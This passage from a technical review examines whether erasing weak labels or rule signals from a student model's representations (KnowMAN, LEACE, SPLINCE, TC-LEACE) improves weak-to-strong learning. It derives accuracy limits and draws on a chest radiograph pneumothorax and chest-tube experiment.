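The extractor is trained to minimise the total. At λ = 0.5 it should keep the label and hide which of the two rules produced it, while at λ = 2 it should hide the label too. The change happens at λ = 1 for any number of rules, provided that each text matches exactly one, because D then equals C plus the difficulty of telling apart rules that give the same label. Real training does not reach this ideal, and März and colleagues got good results with λ well above 1. But the calculation shows how a strong adversary could erase the label along with the rule.

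Keeping only the weak label would not correct any mistakes either, since the student would still reproduce the label exactly. Any benefit has to come from which features a real network uses to predict the label. The word "subscribe" helps both the classifier and the discriminator. A general tone of self-promotion helps the classifier but helps the discriminator less, because it is common to both spam rules. The reversed gradient therefore pushes the network towards using the tone, which may also identify spam that contains neither rule's phrase.

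This suggests a more precise design, in which the discriminator would choose only among rules that give the same label. That would push the network to erase the two harmless dimensions but not the third. März and colleagues have a similar aim, since they want the network to learn information associated with all the rules for a class. However, their discriminator chooses among all the rules, so the result depends on λ.

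März and colleagues also had a practical reason to weaken the signal rather than delete it. They argue that keywords are often the most typical and reliable evidence for a class, so a student that never sees them may predict much worse. This was their objection to earlier work that removed the signal from the text, for example by stripping out the emoticons used to label the sentiment of tweets.

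### What more erasure did to accuracy

The 2021 experiments measured accuracy but not whether the network relied less on the rules. März, Asgari and colleagues (2022), in *XPASC*, introduced a score for this. For each word in a text, they measured how much the prediction changed when they removed the word. They multiplied this by the word's association with the class minus its association with the rules that fired, then averaged over the data. A high score means the network relies on words associated more with the class than with a particular rule. They calculated the score from weakly labelled training data, so "class" here means the weak label, and the score cannot show whether a word is associated with the true label.

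On spam, spouse and IMDb, the score generally rose with λ, so the adversary worked roughly as intended. The trend was less clear on a fourth dataset, which sorts questions into six types. But the λ with the highest score never gave the best predictions. Spam accuracy peaked at λ = 2. On the spouse task and IMDb, the best λ was 0.5, and performance fell when λ exceeded 1, sharply on the spouse task. On the question dataset, the best λ was 0.001.

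The spouse result suggests that reusing a value of λ is risky. In 2021, März and colleagues chose λ = 5 for the same task and language model. In the follow-up, they dropped the sentences that matched no rule and averaged over 15 runs, and the best value was 0.5.

Networks with no erasure often had higher generalization scores than KnowMAN. März and colleagues suggest that this is because KnowMAN has more layers and so overfits more easily. Snorkel, which estimates each rule's accuracy from the rules' agreements and conflicts, had the highest generalization score on the spouse task and IMDb but predicted worse than most of the methods compared, so a student's low dependence on the rules is not evidence that it has learned the task.

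Individual examples are mixed too. In a sentence about a man's daughter and his second wife, the network without erasure relied most on "father", which goes with a rule for "not spouses". With λ at 4 it relied on "wife". In a sentence about Kim Kardashian at a fashion show, the most important word changed from "husband" to "pouty". This made the answer correct, but "pouty" is not a good reason for it. The network shifted from a misleading rule's word to one that goes with the correct class in 267 spouse sentences, 12 spam comments and only 7 film reviews.

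### The gold labels needed to choose λ

The rule tags require no gold labels, but choosing λ did. For the spouse task and IMDb, März and colleagues tuned λ and other settings on validation sets, which are examples kept aside for this purpose. notebook.community's *Intro. to Snorkel*, a tutorial on the spouse task, describes the corresponding set as hand-labelled by its creators. In the standard version of the dataset, this set has 2,811 sentences. The IMDb reviews come with their true sentiment, so their validation set probably had gold labels too. Spam had no validation set, so the team took λ = 2 from earlier work on adapting classifiers to new subjects.

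Weak validation labels appear to be a poor substitute for clean ones. Zhu and colleagues tested five other ways of learning from weak labels on eight datasets. When they chose the settings on weakly labelled validation sets, the students did no better than with random settings and barely beat the weak labels themselves. We should expect the same for λ, because a student that copies the rules' mistakes scores higher on a validation set that repeats them.

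Gold validation labels solved that problem, but they could also have been used for training. On most of the text classification tasks, training directly on about ten gold examples per class worked better than using the same examples to tune one of the best weak-label methods. KnowMAN was not among the methods tested, but a team with 2,811 gold labels should check whether training on them would work better. In its benchmark, *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) counts weak labels as useful only if they help a student significantly beat one trained on the validation set alone.

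### Deleting the keyword, or giving it a separate branch

Dong and colleagues found that deletion can work after all. They removed the keywords from the training texts, trained a classifier on what remained, and used its confidence to select the half of the weak labels most likely to be right. On a dataset of newsgroup posts, a student scored 80.1% when trained on all the weak labels, 86.4% when it started from the selected half, and 90.6% when it started from only the correct labels.

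When they did not know the keywords, they deleted about 90% of the words at random. If a text has one keyword and 27 other words that point to its true class, this removes the keyword and keeps at least one of the others 85% of the time, by their formula. Deleting a keyword is much milder than making a representation independent of the rule, because the remaining words can still indicate the label. The classifier that worked without the keywords also only had to judge which labels to trust. But random deletion did not significantly improve results when the weak labels came from a language model's measure of similarity rather than keywords, so it may not help a student whose supervisor is another model.

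The tags can also expose wrong labels without erasure. Sedova and colleagues repeatedly held out the texts that some of the rules had labelled, trained a model on the rest, and gave less weight to held-out texts where the model's prediction contradicted the rule's label. With DistilBERT, this gave an accuracy of 0.94 on spam and 0.73 on IMDb, but an F1 of 0.16 on the spouse task. KnowMAN did worse on spam but better on IMDb and the spouse task.

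Stephan, Kougia and Roth (2022), in *SepLL*, went in the opposite direction and trained the student to predict which rules fit a text. Their network has a task branch, which gives each class a score, and a rule branch, which gives each rule a score of its own. The prediction for a rule adds the two:

score for "subscribe" = task branch's score for "spam" + rule branch's score for "subscribe"

All the spam rules share the first term, so that term can capture whatever they have in common. The user keeps only the task branch's output. The design relies on each rule belonging to one class, which is also what makes erasure risky.

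Across eight tasks, this method averaged 83.1, compared with 77.7 for plain RoBERTa trained on majority-vote labels and 72.3 for KnowMAN. KnowMAN beat plain RoBERTa only on the spouse task. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap, because Stephan and colleagues ran KnowMAN with settings close to the original ones and most of its shortfall came from two sets of reviews. Their own method also used gold validation labels to decide when to stop training. The task branch could still predict which rules matched a text, with an average F1 of 88.5%, so the student improved while keeping much of that information.

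## Erasing the supervisor's predicted label: the limit on student accuracy

When each rule always gives the same label, erasing the rule can also erase the label by accident. A team could also erase the weak label on purpose, which needs no gold labels because every training input already has a weak label. But a good supervisor's labels are mostly correct, so a student whose answers carry no information about them has to get many questions wrong.

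### The most a fully erased student can get right

If erasure makes the student's answers statistically independent of the weak label, the student can score at most 70% in the running example, even if it could otherwise answer every question correctly. The supervisor scores 80%. The true answer is "yes" for 400 of the 500 questions that the supervisor labelled "yes" and for 100 of the 500 that it labelled "no". Independence requires the student to answer "yes" equally often in both groups. If it answers "yes" 400 times in each, at least 300 of its "yes" answers in the group labelled "no" are wrong. If it answers "yes" 100 times in each, at least 300 of its "no" answers in the group labelled "yes" are wrong. Any number in between also produces at least 300 errors in total, and any number outside that range produces more.

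The general limit takes three lines. Let *a* now be the supervisor's accuracy in each class, 0.8 in the running example, and let *e* be, as before, the share of its mistakes that the student copies. Let *s* be the share of all questions that both answer correctly. With balanced classes, the supervisor says "yes" half the time, so a student whose answers are independent of the weak label agrees with it on exactly half the questions:

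*s* + (1 − *a*)*e* = 0.5

The student is right on the shared correct answers and on the mistakes it avoids:

student accuracy = *s* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)

Substituting for *s* gives

student accuracy = 0.5 + (1 − *a*)(1 − 2*e*)

This is largest when the student copies no mistakes at all (*e* = 0), and the limit is then 1.5 − *a*.

| Supervisor's accuracy | Limit for a fully erased student | Difference |
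|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 |

The formula also shows that a fully erased student's accuracy is 50% plus whatever it gains on the supervisor's mistakes, so a better supervisor leaves it less to gain. At the limit in the running example, the student avoids all 200 mistakes, but its 300 errors all fall on questions that the supervisor got right, so the erasure has destroyed only correct knowledge that the two shared. With a ceiling of 90%, the PGR would be (70 − 80) / (90 − 80) = −1.

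Realistic supervisors are often above the break-even accuracy. In the experiments in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, the average supervisor was right 79.2% of the time. If its mistakes were equally common in two balanced classes, complete erasure would limit student accuracy to 70.8%. The students averaged 75.1% before they saw any weak labels, so they would be less accurate than if they had skipped weak-to-strong training.

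### The same limit in research on fairness

The limit is an instance of a theorem by Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. They studied classifiers that must say "yes" at the same rate to two groups of people, such as women and men, and proved that

error rate in one group + error rate in the other ≥ difference in the groups' true rates of "yes"

Within a group, the rate at which the classifier predicts "yes" can differ from the true rate by at most its error rate there. If it predicts "yes" equally often in both groups, the two error rates must therefore add up to at least the difference between the true rates.

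To apply this to a weak supervisor, let the two groups be the questions it labelled "yes" and those it labelled "no". Their true rates differ by *a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1, which is the association between the weak label and the truth. The groups are equally large, so the overall error rate is at least half this difference, or *a* − 0.5.

As Zhao and Gordon point out, the theorem gives both groups equal weight whatever their size, so overall accuracy can stay high when one group is small. For example, suppose only 100 of 1,000 questions have the answer "yes" and the supervisor is still right on 80% of each class. It labels 260 questions "yes", 80 of them correctly. A fully erased student can reach 92.7% accuracy, well above its supervisor, but it finds only 27 of the 100 true "yes" answers. Always answering "no" would give 90% accuracy. When one answer is rare, accuracy is therefore a poor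 measure of how much this erasure harms the student.

Partial erasure is less harmful. If the student says "yes" more often in one group than in the other by a gap *g*, the same proof gives a limit of 1.5 − *a* + *g*/2, up to a maximum of 1. The ordinary student in the running example says "yes" to 88% of the questions labelled "yes" and to 12% of the others, a gap of 76 points. A perfect student would have a gap of 60 points, because that is the association between the weak label and the truth. Erasure could therefore remove the first 16 points without lowering the limit, but each further point lowers it by half a point. This suggests that a team should stop when the gap is 2*a* − 1, not zero. However, finding *a* takes some gold labels, so the team can no longer choose what to erase without them.

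Another way to avoid this limit is to require something weaker than independence. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) recommends accuracy parity, meaning equal error rates in the two groups, because it does not rule out a perfect classifier. But this condition is too weak to be useful with a weak supervisor. A student that exactly copies the supervisor in the running example is wrong on 20% of the questions in each group, so it satisfies accuracy parity. A more suitable condition would be that the student's answers are independent of the weak label among questions with the same true answer. This would allow a perfect student while ruling out an exact copy of the supervisor, but enforcing it requires knowing the true answers.

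### What linear erasure takes with it

Linear erasure does not make the student's answers independent of the weak label, so the limit of 1.5 − *a* does not apply to it. The two-coordinate student described earlier could still answer all 1,000 questions after LEACE, while the one-coordinate student could only guess. The law of total covariance explains the difference. If X is the student's representation, then

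Cov(X, weak label) = (2*a* − 1) × Cov(X, truth) + within-class term

The within-class term is the covariance of X with the weak label among questions with the same true answer, averaged over the two classes. Among questions whose true answer is "yes", the weak label varies only because the supervisor is sometimes wrong, so the term measures how closely the representation tracks the supervisor's mistakes. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, use the same decomposition to study private attributes in medical images.

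If the mistakes are random within each class, as when an annotator presses the wrong key one time in five, the within-class term is zero. The covariance with the weak label is then a constant multiple of the covariance with the truth. LEACE makes the first covariance zero, so the second becomes zero too, and no linear predictor of the truth can beat a constant guess. This holds for any supervisor that is not exactly at chance. With *a* = 0.6, a fully erased student could in principle score 90%, but LEACE would still remove all the linear signal for the truth.

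Random mistakes are also the ones students copy least, as Burns and colleagues found when they flipped gold labels at random. So linear erasure of the weak label reduces student accuracy most when the supervisor's mistakes are random, which is when erasure is least needed.

Some of the linear signal for the truth survives erasure only if the supervisor tends to err in one direction on some kind of question. For example, a supervisor might label long questions "yes" too often and short ones "no" too often. Length then correlates with the weak label "yes" in both true classes, so the within-class term includes length, and the weak label's direction differs from the truth's. But if the supervisor makes more mistakes of both kinds on long questions, length correlates with the weak label "no" among the true "yes" questions and with "yes" among the true "no" questions. With balanced classes, these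 two effects cancel in the average, and LEACE removes all the linear signal for the truth, as it does with random mistakes.

How much survives depends on how large this tendency is. Let *r* be the length of the within-class term divided by the length of Cov(X, truth), both measured after whitening, and suppose that the two are perpendicular. The share of the truth's linear signal (the variance in the true answer that the best linear predictor can explain) that LEACE leaves is

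*r*² / ((2*a* − 1)² + *r*²)

| Supervisor's accuracy | *r* | Share of linear signal left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 (the two-coordinate student) | 64% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 50% |

Erasure also changes the surviving signal for the truth in an unhelpful way. He et al. prove that if the weak label is linearly guarded and some linear signal for the truth remains, that signal must vary with the weak label among questions with the same true answer. In the two-coordinate case, questions whose true answer is "yes" end up at 0.4 where the supervisor was right and at 1.6 where it was wrong. The questions that the supervisor got right are now closest to the decision boundary, so noise affects them most. Suppose the student's first coordinate before erasure is the true answer (+1 or −1) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the student answers by the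 coordinate's sign. It makes about 23 errors per 1,000 questions before erasure and about 170 after it, nearly all of them on questions that the supervisor got right.

Removing the weak label completely, including its nonlinear traces, would bring back the limit of 1.5 − *a* and would also be difficult. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a function that guarantees complete erasure, but using it requires knowing the distribution of the representations, which, according to the paper, is hard to estimate from few samples.

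Erasing the weak label before training also causes a problem. If a team erases the label linearly and then fits a linear answer layer on the weak labels, the layer learns nothing, because the erasure has made those labels linearly unpredictable. If more layers follow the eraser, training can succeed only by recovering the weak label nonlinearly. It therefore makes more sense to apply the eraser after the student has finished training. The team can then keep the old answer layer or refit it on gold labels.

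### SPLINCE: protecting the truth's direction

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, developed a linear eraser that protects a chosen task. They call it SPLINCE, for "Simultaneous Projection for LINear concept removal and Covariance prEservation". If P is the matrix that multiplies the centred representation, SPLINCE is the smallest average squared change that satisfies two conditions:

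- P × Cov(X, concept) = 0, which gives linear guardedness;
- P × Cov(X, task label) = Cov(X, task label), which leaves the task's covariance as it was.

LEACE imposes only the condition on the concept. After whitening, both LEACE and SPLINCE remove the concept's direction by moving each point parallel to it. LEACE moves the points onto the space perpendicular to that direction, while SPLINCE moves them onto a space that contains the task's direction.

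In the two-coordinate case, suppose the student's answer layer uses only the coordinate that holds the weak label, so the student copies every mistake the supervisor makes. LEACE sets that coordinate to zero, and the student can only guess. SPLINCE replaces it with a positive multiple of *t* − 0.6*w*, the same combination that LEACE leaves in the other coordinate. The sign of this combination always matches the true answer, so the student gets all 1,000 questions right without any retraining.

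This result is idealised, but it shows when SPLINCE can help. Holstege and colleagues prove that LEACE and SPLINCE lead to exactly the same predictions if someone fits a new linear classifier after the erasure without a penalty on large weights. The predictions differ if the existing answer layer stays in place or if the new one is fitted with that penalty. SPLINCE puts the remaining information where the existing layer can use it, but it does not recover any information that LEACE loses.

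Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on short biographies, where the task was to recognise professors and the concept to erase was gender. They varied how often being a professor coincided with being male, fine-tuned BERT, erased gender from its last layer and fitted a new classifier with a penalty. The test set had no association between gender and profession. SPLINCE beat earlier erasure methods on this data and on WinoBias, which tests whether language models resolve pronouns by relying on gender stereotypes about jobs. The advantage should be greatest when task and concept are strongly associated, because erasing the concept then does the most harm to the task.

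The results carry over only in part. When the erased concept is gender, it makes sense to use a test set where gender and profession are not associated, because a fair classifier should work equally well when professors are as likely to be women as men. Zhao and Gordon's theorem does not limit accuracy there. But if a weak supervisor is better than chance, its labels are always associated with the true labels, including on the questions the student will answer after training.

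SPLINCE also needs gold labels, so it gives up the main advantage of erasing the weak label. Its task label has to be the true label, because using the weak label as both task and concept would require P to set a direction to zero and also leave it unchanged. The same contradiction arises with gold labels whenever the two covariances are parallel, so SPLINCE has no solution when the supervisor's mistakes are random within each class. In that case, the team could find the true label's direction from weak labels alone, but SPLINCE could not preserve it because it is the same direction being erased.

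If the directions are nearly parallel, SPLINCE has to stretch a small remaining signal back to its original size, which stretches the noise too. Using a small set of gold labels would add more noise. After whitening, the squared error in an estimated covariance is roughly the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. For a representation with 768 dimensions, that is about 0.08 with 10,000 weak labels but 7.7 with 100 gold labels. The squared covariance itself cannot exceed 1 if the labels are coded with unit variance, so with 100 gold labels SPLINCE would mostly preserve noise.

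### How much the student and supervisor share

The experiments in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* give an idea of what erasure puts at risk in real models. Goel and colleagues reported how often the supervisor, a gold-trained copy of the strong model, and at least one of the two were right. Averaged over 12 pairs of models and 15 yes/no tasks, the figures were 79.2%, 86.3% and 89.2%. They imply the following split of the test questions, with the weakly trained student's accuracy on each part in brackets:

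| | Gold-trained copy right | Gold-trained copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 76.3% (97%) | 2.9% (42%) |
| Supervisor wrong | 10.0% (72%) | 10.8% (12%) |

The supervisor therefore already correctly answered about 88% of the questions that the strong model could answer with gold training. Erasure could at most prevent the mistakes that the student copied, which were 28% of the bottom-left cell, or 2.8% of all questions. The student had kept the shared correct answers on about 74% of all questions. If erasure prevented every copied mistake but lost 4% of those shared answers, the student would be no more accurate.

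The top-right cell, where only the supervisor was correct, is small. Part of the 42% may also be chance, since training the same models on a different random half of the data changed around 11% of their answers. But Goel and colleagues argue that the supervisor's extra knowledge raises the true ceiling from 86.3% to 89.2%.

Students also copied the supervisor more on the questions they were trained on. Of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the gold-trained copy got right, students answered only 56% correctly in the training set, compared with 72% among new questions. An eraser fitted on the training questions may therefore remove a stronger trace of the weak label than the student shows on new ones. Fitting the eraser on new questions would avoid this, and those questions would need only weak labels.

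To study when students gain most, Goel and colleagues developed a measure of similarity between two models:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each answer, but accuracies are enough when the models give definite answers to yes/no questions. The ordinary student in the running example is right on 84% of questions and agrees with its supervisor on 88%. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 70.4%, so the similarity is 0.59. A perfect student would score 0. A fully erased student at the 70% limit would score −0.32, because it makes mistakes only on questions the supervisor gets right. Complete erasure therefore goes beyond removing the supervisor's influence and makes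 the student disagree with the supervisor more often than it would if their mistakes were unrelated.

Across tasks, the similarity between student and supervisor before training correlated at −0.85 with the student's gain from the weak labels. Much of this correlation arose because some supervisors were further ahead of their students than others. After Goel and colleagues controlled for that gap in accuracy, the correlation was −0.35, still statistically significant. They had also dropped three weaker supervisors after finding that some students got worse, so the result applies mainly to supervisors that start out ahead.

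This makes erasing the weak label less promising on tasks where the models are similar. On those tasks, the student tends to make the supervisor's mistakes even before any training on weak labels, so it probably has few better answers of its own. On tasks where the models differ more, the student has more of these better answers, but it also learns more from the labels that the erasure would hide.

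## Erasing a variable tied to the right answer: the chest radiograph experiment

A good supervisor's labels are closely associated with the truth, so fully erasing them limits the student's accuracy, and linear erasure can remove the truth's direction too. He et al. measured this kind of damage on real images, though their experiment used no weak labels. The task is to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on a chest radiograph, and the variable to erase is whether the image shows a chest tube. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube to drain the trapped air, so most patients with a tube have the condition.

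### The tube as a weak label

A classifier that learns to spot tubes can look accurate while missing the patients who most need a diagnosis. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2019) notes that patients with a tube are already receiving treatment. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that the 2019 paper's classifier had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with tubes but 0.770 on images without. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a classifier scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it.

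He and colleagues used 19,237 radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, on which experts had outlined both collapsed lungs and tubes. Their counts give this table:

| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 |

In terms of weak supervision, the diagnosis is the truth and a tube is the weak label "yes". A pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so the association, measured as the difference between these rates, is 0.77. On balanced data, a weak supervisor that is right about 88% of the time would have the same association with the truth.

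The comparison is limited because Burns and colleagues approximately balanced the classes in their language tasks, whereas only 17% of these radiographs show a pneumothorax. If the tube were used as the supervisor, its labels would miss 61% of the true cases and wrongly flag only 1% of the other images, so nearly all the errors would be missed cases.

The experiment by He and colleagues also had a different purpose, which was to protect privacy. A hospital might want to share processed images for diagnosis without revealing who has had invasive treatment. Their classifiers therefore learned from true diagnoses, not from tube status. The experiment shows how much information about the true diagnosis survives erasure, but not whether erasure would help a student trained on wrong labels. The image encoder was also frozen, whereas a student's layers usually keep changing during training.

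### Why the tube cannot be guarded both ways

LEACE hides the tube's presence from linear classifiers across all images. Another option is to hide it separately among images with the same diagnosis. The result of He and colleagues mentioned earlier implies that no representation can do both and still help a linear classifier predict the diagnosis.

The proof is short. Suppose that the representation guards the tube within each diagnosis. Any linear score then has one mean, *g*₁, for images with a pneumothorax and another, *g*₀, for images without, whether or not there is a tube. Its means over the two tube groups are

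with a tube: 0.88*g*₁ + 0.12*g*₀

without a tube: 0.11*g*₁ + 0.89*g*₀

These differ by 0.77(*g*₁ − *g*₀). Guarding the tube across all images requires this difference to be zero, so *g*₁ = *g*₀ and the score has the same mean for both diagnoses. The same argument holds for any nonzero association. He and colleagues also prove a nonlinear version, so a more powerful eraser does not avoid the conflict.

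Suppose a pneumothorax raises a useful score by 1, with or without a tube. By the same arithmetic, LEACE has to lower the score of every image with a tube by 0.77 relative to the rest to give the two tube groups the same mean. On average, an untreated pneumothorax then still scores 1 above an image with neither condition nor tube, but a treated one scores only 0.23 above it. In the weak-label setting, the treated cases correspond to questions whose true answer is "yes" and that the supervisor got right, so erasure damages correct knowledge that the supervisor and student share.

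### What erasing the tube cost

The encoder, RAD-DINO, was trained on chest radiographs and turns each image into 768 numbers. He and colleagues divided the patients into five folds and tested on each in turn, so no patient's images appeared in both training and test data. Within the training folds, they fit the eraser and the diagnosis classifiers on 80% of the patients. They used the other 20% to train attackers, which are classifiers trained to recover tube status from the erased representation.

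All the figures below are AUROCs. The last column is for an eraser that works only within each diagnosis.

| Test | No erasure | LEACE | Within-diagnosis erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Treated pneumothorax against neither, linear | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Untreated pneumothorax against neither, linear | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
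| Tube among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE lowered the linear classifier's score by 0.176. About 73% of this drop came from comparing an image with a tube to an image without one, which is where damage should occur according to the proof. Treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones, although they had been easier before.

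The classifier also got worse at detecting untreated cases, which correspond to those the supervisor wrongly labels negative. A weakly supervised student might do better on these cases after erasure, because training on tube status would teach it to reject them and erasure could weaken that tendency. The classifiers in this experiment had learned from true diagnoses, so they had no such mistake to correct.

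SPLINCE made almost no difference. Retrained linear classifiers scored within 0.003 of those that used LEACE, as theory predicts.

The small neural network lost only 0.021, because LEACE leaves nonlinear traces of the diagnosis that a network can still use. But a network can also use nonlinear traces of the tube. For a student with several layers after the eraser, linear erasure may therefore do little to harm its diagnoses or to reduce its reliance on the tube.

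He and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts the loss for linear classifiers before any erasure. It assumes that scores are normally distributed with equal spread in all four groups and that erasure leaves the separation within each tube group unchanged. We can apply it to balanced weak supervision. Suppose that, among questions with the same weak label, a student ranks a true "yes" above a true "no" 88.6% of the time, like the linear classifier on images without a tube. The formula then gives these AUROCs after LEACE:

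| Supervisor's accuracy | Pairs where the supervisor was right on both | Pairs where it was wrong on both | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

The student gets better at ranking the questions the supervisor got wrong, but a good supervisor gets few wrong. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time, it gets both questions right in 64% of pairs and both wrong in only 4%.

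On the radiographs, the formula somewhat overestimated the loss from pairs with different tube status, predicting 0.146 when the measured loss was 0.128. He and colleagues attribute the difference to the eraser, which removed information about tube status only approximately on new patients.

### How a test can miss what remains

After LEACE, the best attacker could still recover tube status among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. Two common checks would have missed this. One was a linear classifier for the tube, trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser. It scored exactly 0.5, but LEACE guarantees that result whatever tube information remains elsewhere.

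The other check compares the attacker with someone who knows only the diagnosis. That person could predict the tube with an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.77/2, or about 0.886, because the diagnosis and the tube are associated. An attacker given the erased representation but not the diagnosis scored 0.804, so it seemed to have learned nothing beyond the diagnosis, even though it could partly tell treated from untreated patients.

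The same problem would arise with a weak supervisor. In the running example, someone who knew only the true answers could predict the weak labels with an AUROC of 0.8. A student's representation might predict them equally well because it contains the truth or because it contains the supervisor's mistakes. To find out which, a team has to test how well the representation predicts the weak labels among questions with the same true answer, which requires gold labels.

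A cruder eraser can add the information it is meant to remove. He and colleagues tested a method that subtracts from each image the average difference associated with its tube status. Within diagnoses, it raised a neural-network attacker's AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with no erasure, depending on the encoder. This can happen in the running example if the student represents only the truth *t* (+1 or −1), so that questions with the same true answer look identical whatever the weak label *w*. Subtracting the average difference gives *t* − 0.6*w*, which is 0.4 for a true "yes" that the supervisor got right and 1.6 for one it got wrong, so the student's representation now reveals the supervisor's mistakes.

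### Erasing only within each diagnosis

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that some of the concept may remain after removal, but that removal should not destroy task features correlated with the concept. Along these lines, He and colleagues designed an eraser called TC-LEACE, where "TC" stands for "task-conditional".

They calculate how each coordinate varies with tube status, separately for images with and without a pneumothorax. This gives up to two directions, which the eraser removes after whitening the data, just as LEACE removes one. The eraser keeps the part of the tube's direction that exists only because the tube predicts the diagnosis. The equivalent for a weak supervisor would erase its signed errors, which distinguish a false yes from a false no.

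In the two-coordinate case, this method does the opposite of LEACE. It leaves *t* alone and replaces the weak-label coordinate *w* with 0.6*t*. A student that answered by reading *w*, and so copied all 200 mistakes, would now answer all 1,000 questions correctly without retraining. LEACE reduced the student that represents only *t* to guessing, but this method leaves that student unchanged.

The benefit on the radiographs is smaller but still substantial. Within-diagnosis erasure cut the linear classifier's loss by 76%, from 0.176 to 0.042. Some loss remains because the two removed directions overlap with the direction of the diagnosis. Within-diagnosis erasure also did better than LEACE on images without a tube (0.854 against 0.808), so the benefit does not come only from letting the classifier keep using the tube as a shortcut.

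Within a diagnosis, tube status was about as hard to recover after within-diagnosis erasure as after LEACE. With two other encoders, it was slightly easier to recover, by 0.025 and 0.023. Both increases were within the margin of 0.0785 that He and colleagues had set, but that margin is wide because it reflects the noise in the test. Neither eraser stopped nonlinear attackers from recovering tube status, so "within-diagnosis" refers only to the information the method targets and doesn't imply that all of it is removed.

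Once fitted, TC-LEACE applies the same formula to every image and needs no labels, so a student can use it on new questions, where the true answers are unavailable. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a separate LEACE eraser for each true label and uses a predicted label to choose between them. With a weakly supervised student, that prediction might repeat the supervisor's mistakes, and the student would then apply the wrong eraser.

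### The labels it needs

Fitting the eraser requires both labels for the same images. For a weak supervisor, that requires questions with both gold and weak labels, and enough of them in each of the four combinations, including the two scarce ones where the supervisor is wrong.

Only 170 radiographs showed a tube without a pneumothorax, the rarest combination, and about 100 of them were available to fit the eraser in each fold. A direction in 768 dimensions had to be estimated from those 100 images. Among images without a pneumothorax, a linear attacker scored 0.651 after within-diagnosis erasure and 0.608 after LEACE.

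We can estimate the error with an approximation from He and colleagues. After whitening, the squared length of the difference that an eraser misses is roughly

(*d* − 1) / (*n p*(1 − *p*))

where *d* is the number of dimensions, *n* the number of images used to fit the direction and *p* the share with a tube. This comes to about 8 for the 100 images, or a length of 2.8 standard deviations. For LEACE, which can use all the images with a tube, the length is about 1. The approximation holds only when the true difference is large compared with the error, so these figures are rough. An attacker also has to find the leftover direction from its own data, which here included only about 25 images with a tube and no pneumothorax.

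The method works better when estimation error matters less. In a later analysis, He and colleagues fitted the erasers on data that included the test images. The linear attacker then scored close to chance, with 0.502 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.483 among those with one. After LEACE, the scores were 0.564 and 0.530.

A team needs more gold labels as the supervisor improves. He and colleagues required at least 50 images in each combination. If the classes are balanced and the supervisor labels 80% of each correctly, a team would need about 500 gold labels to expect 50 mistakes in each direction. At 95%, it would need about 2,000, and 50 examples may still be too few. A team with that many gold labels could also train the student on them directly.

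### Other uses of the same labels

Balancing the data can serve a similar purpose to erasing within each diagnosis. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* also used RAD-DINO, but with radiographs from another collection. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on 1,152 images in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a tube and no other patient did. On the worst of the four combinations of tube and diagnosis, its accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data.

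They then estimated the tube's direction from 600 images, 150 for each combination of tube and diagnosis. Because the tube and the diagnosis were unrelated in this sample, the average difference between images with and without a tube did not include the effect of the diagnosis. Erasing this direction closed most of the gap. However, the test set had only 25 patients per combination, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points.

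In one respect, the chest radiograph experiment is closer to weak supervision than the privacy experiment is. Its training labels matched tube status exactly, so the classifier could fit them by learning to detect either the labelled condition or the tube. But the labels were all correct, so the experiment did not test whether erasure can overcome wrong ones.

One can also adjust only the final scores and leave the representation alone. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained an image classifier on data in which tubes and pneumothoraces usually occurred together. Its AUROC was 0.995 when comparing treated cases with images that had neither, but 0.226 when comparing untreated cases with images that had only a tube. They then recalibrated the scores separately for images with and without a tube, as though a pneumothorax were equally common in both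 groups. Both AUROCs became 0.73, so the classifier's representation must have contained information about the diagnosis that its original scores did not reflect.

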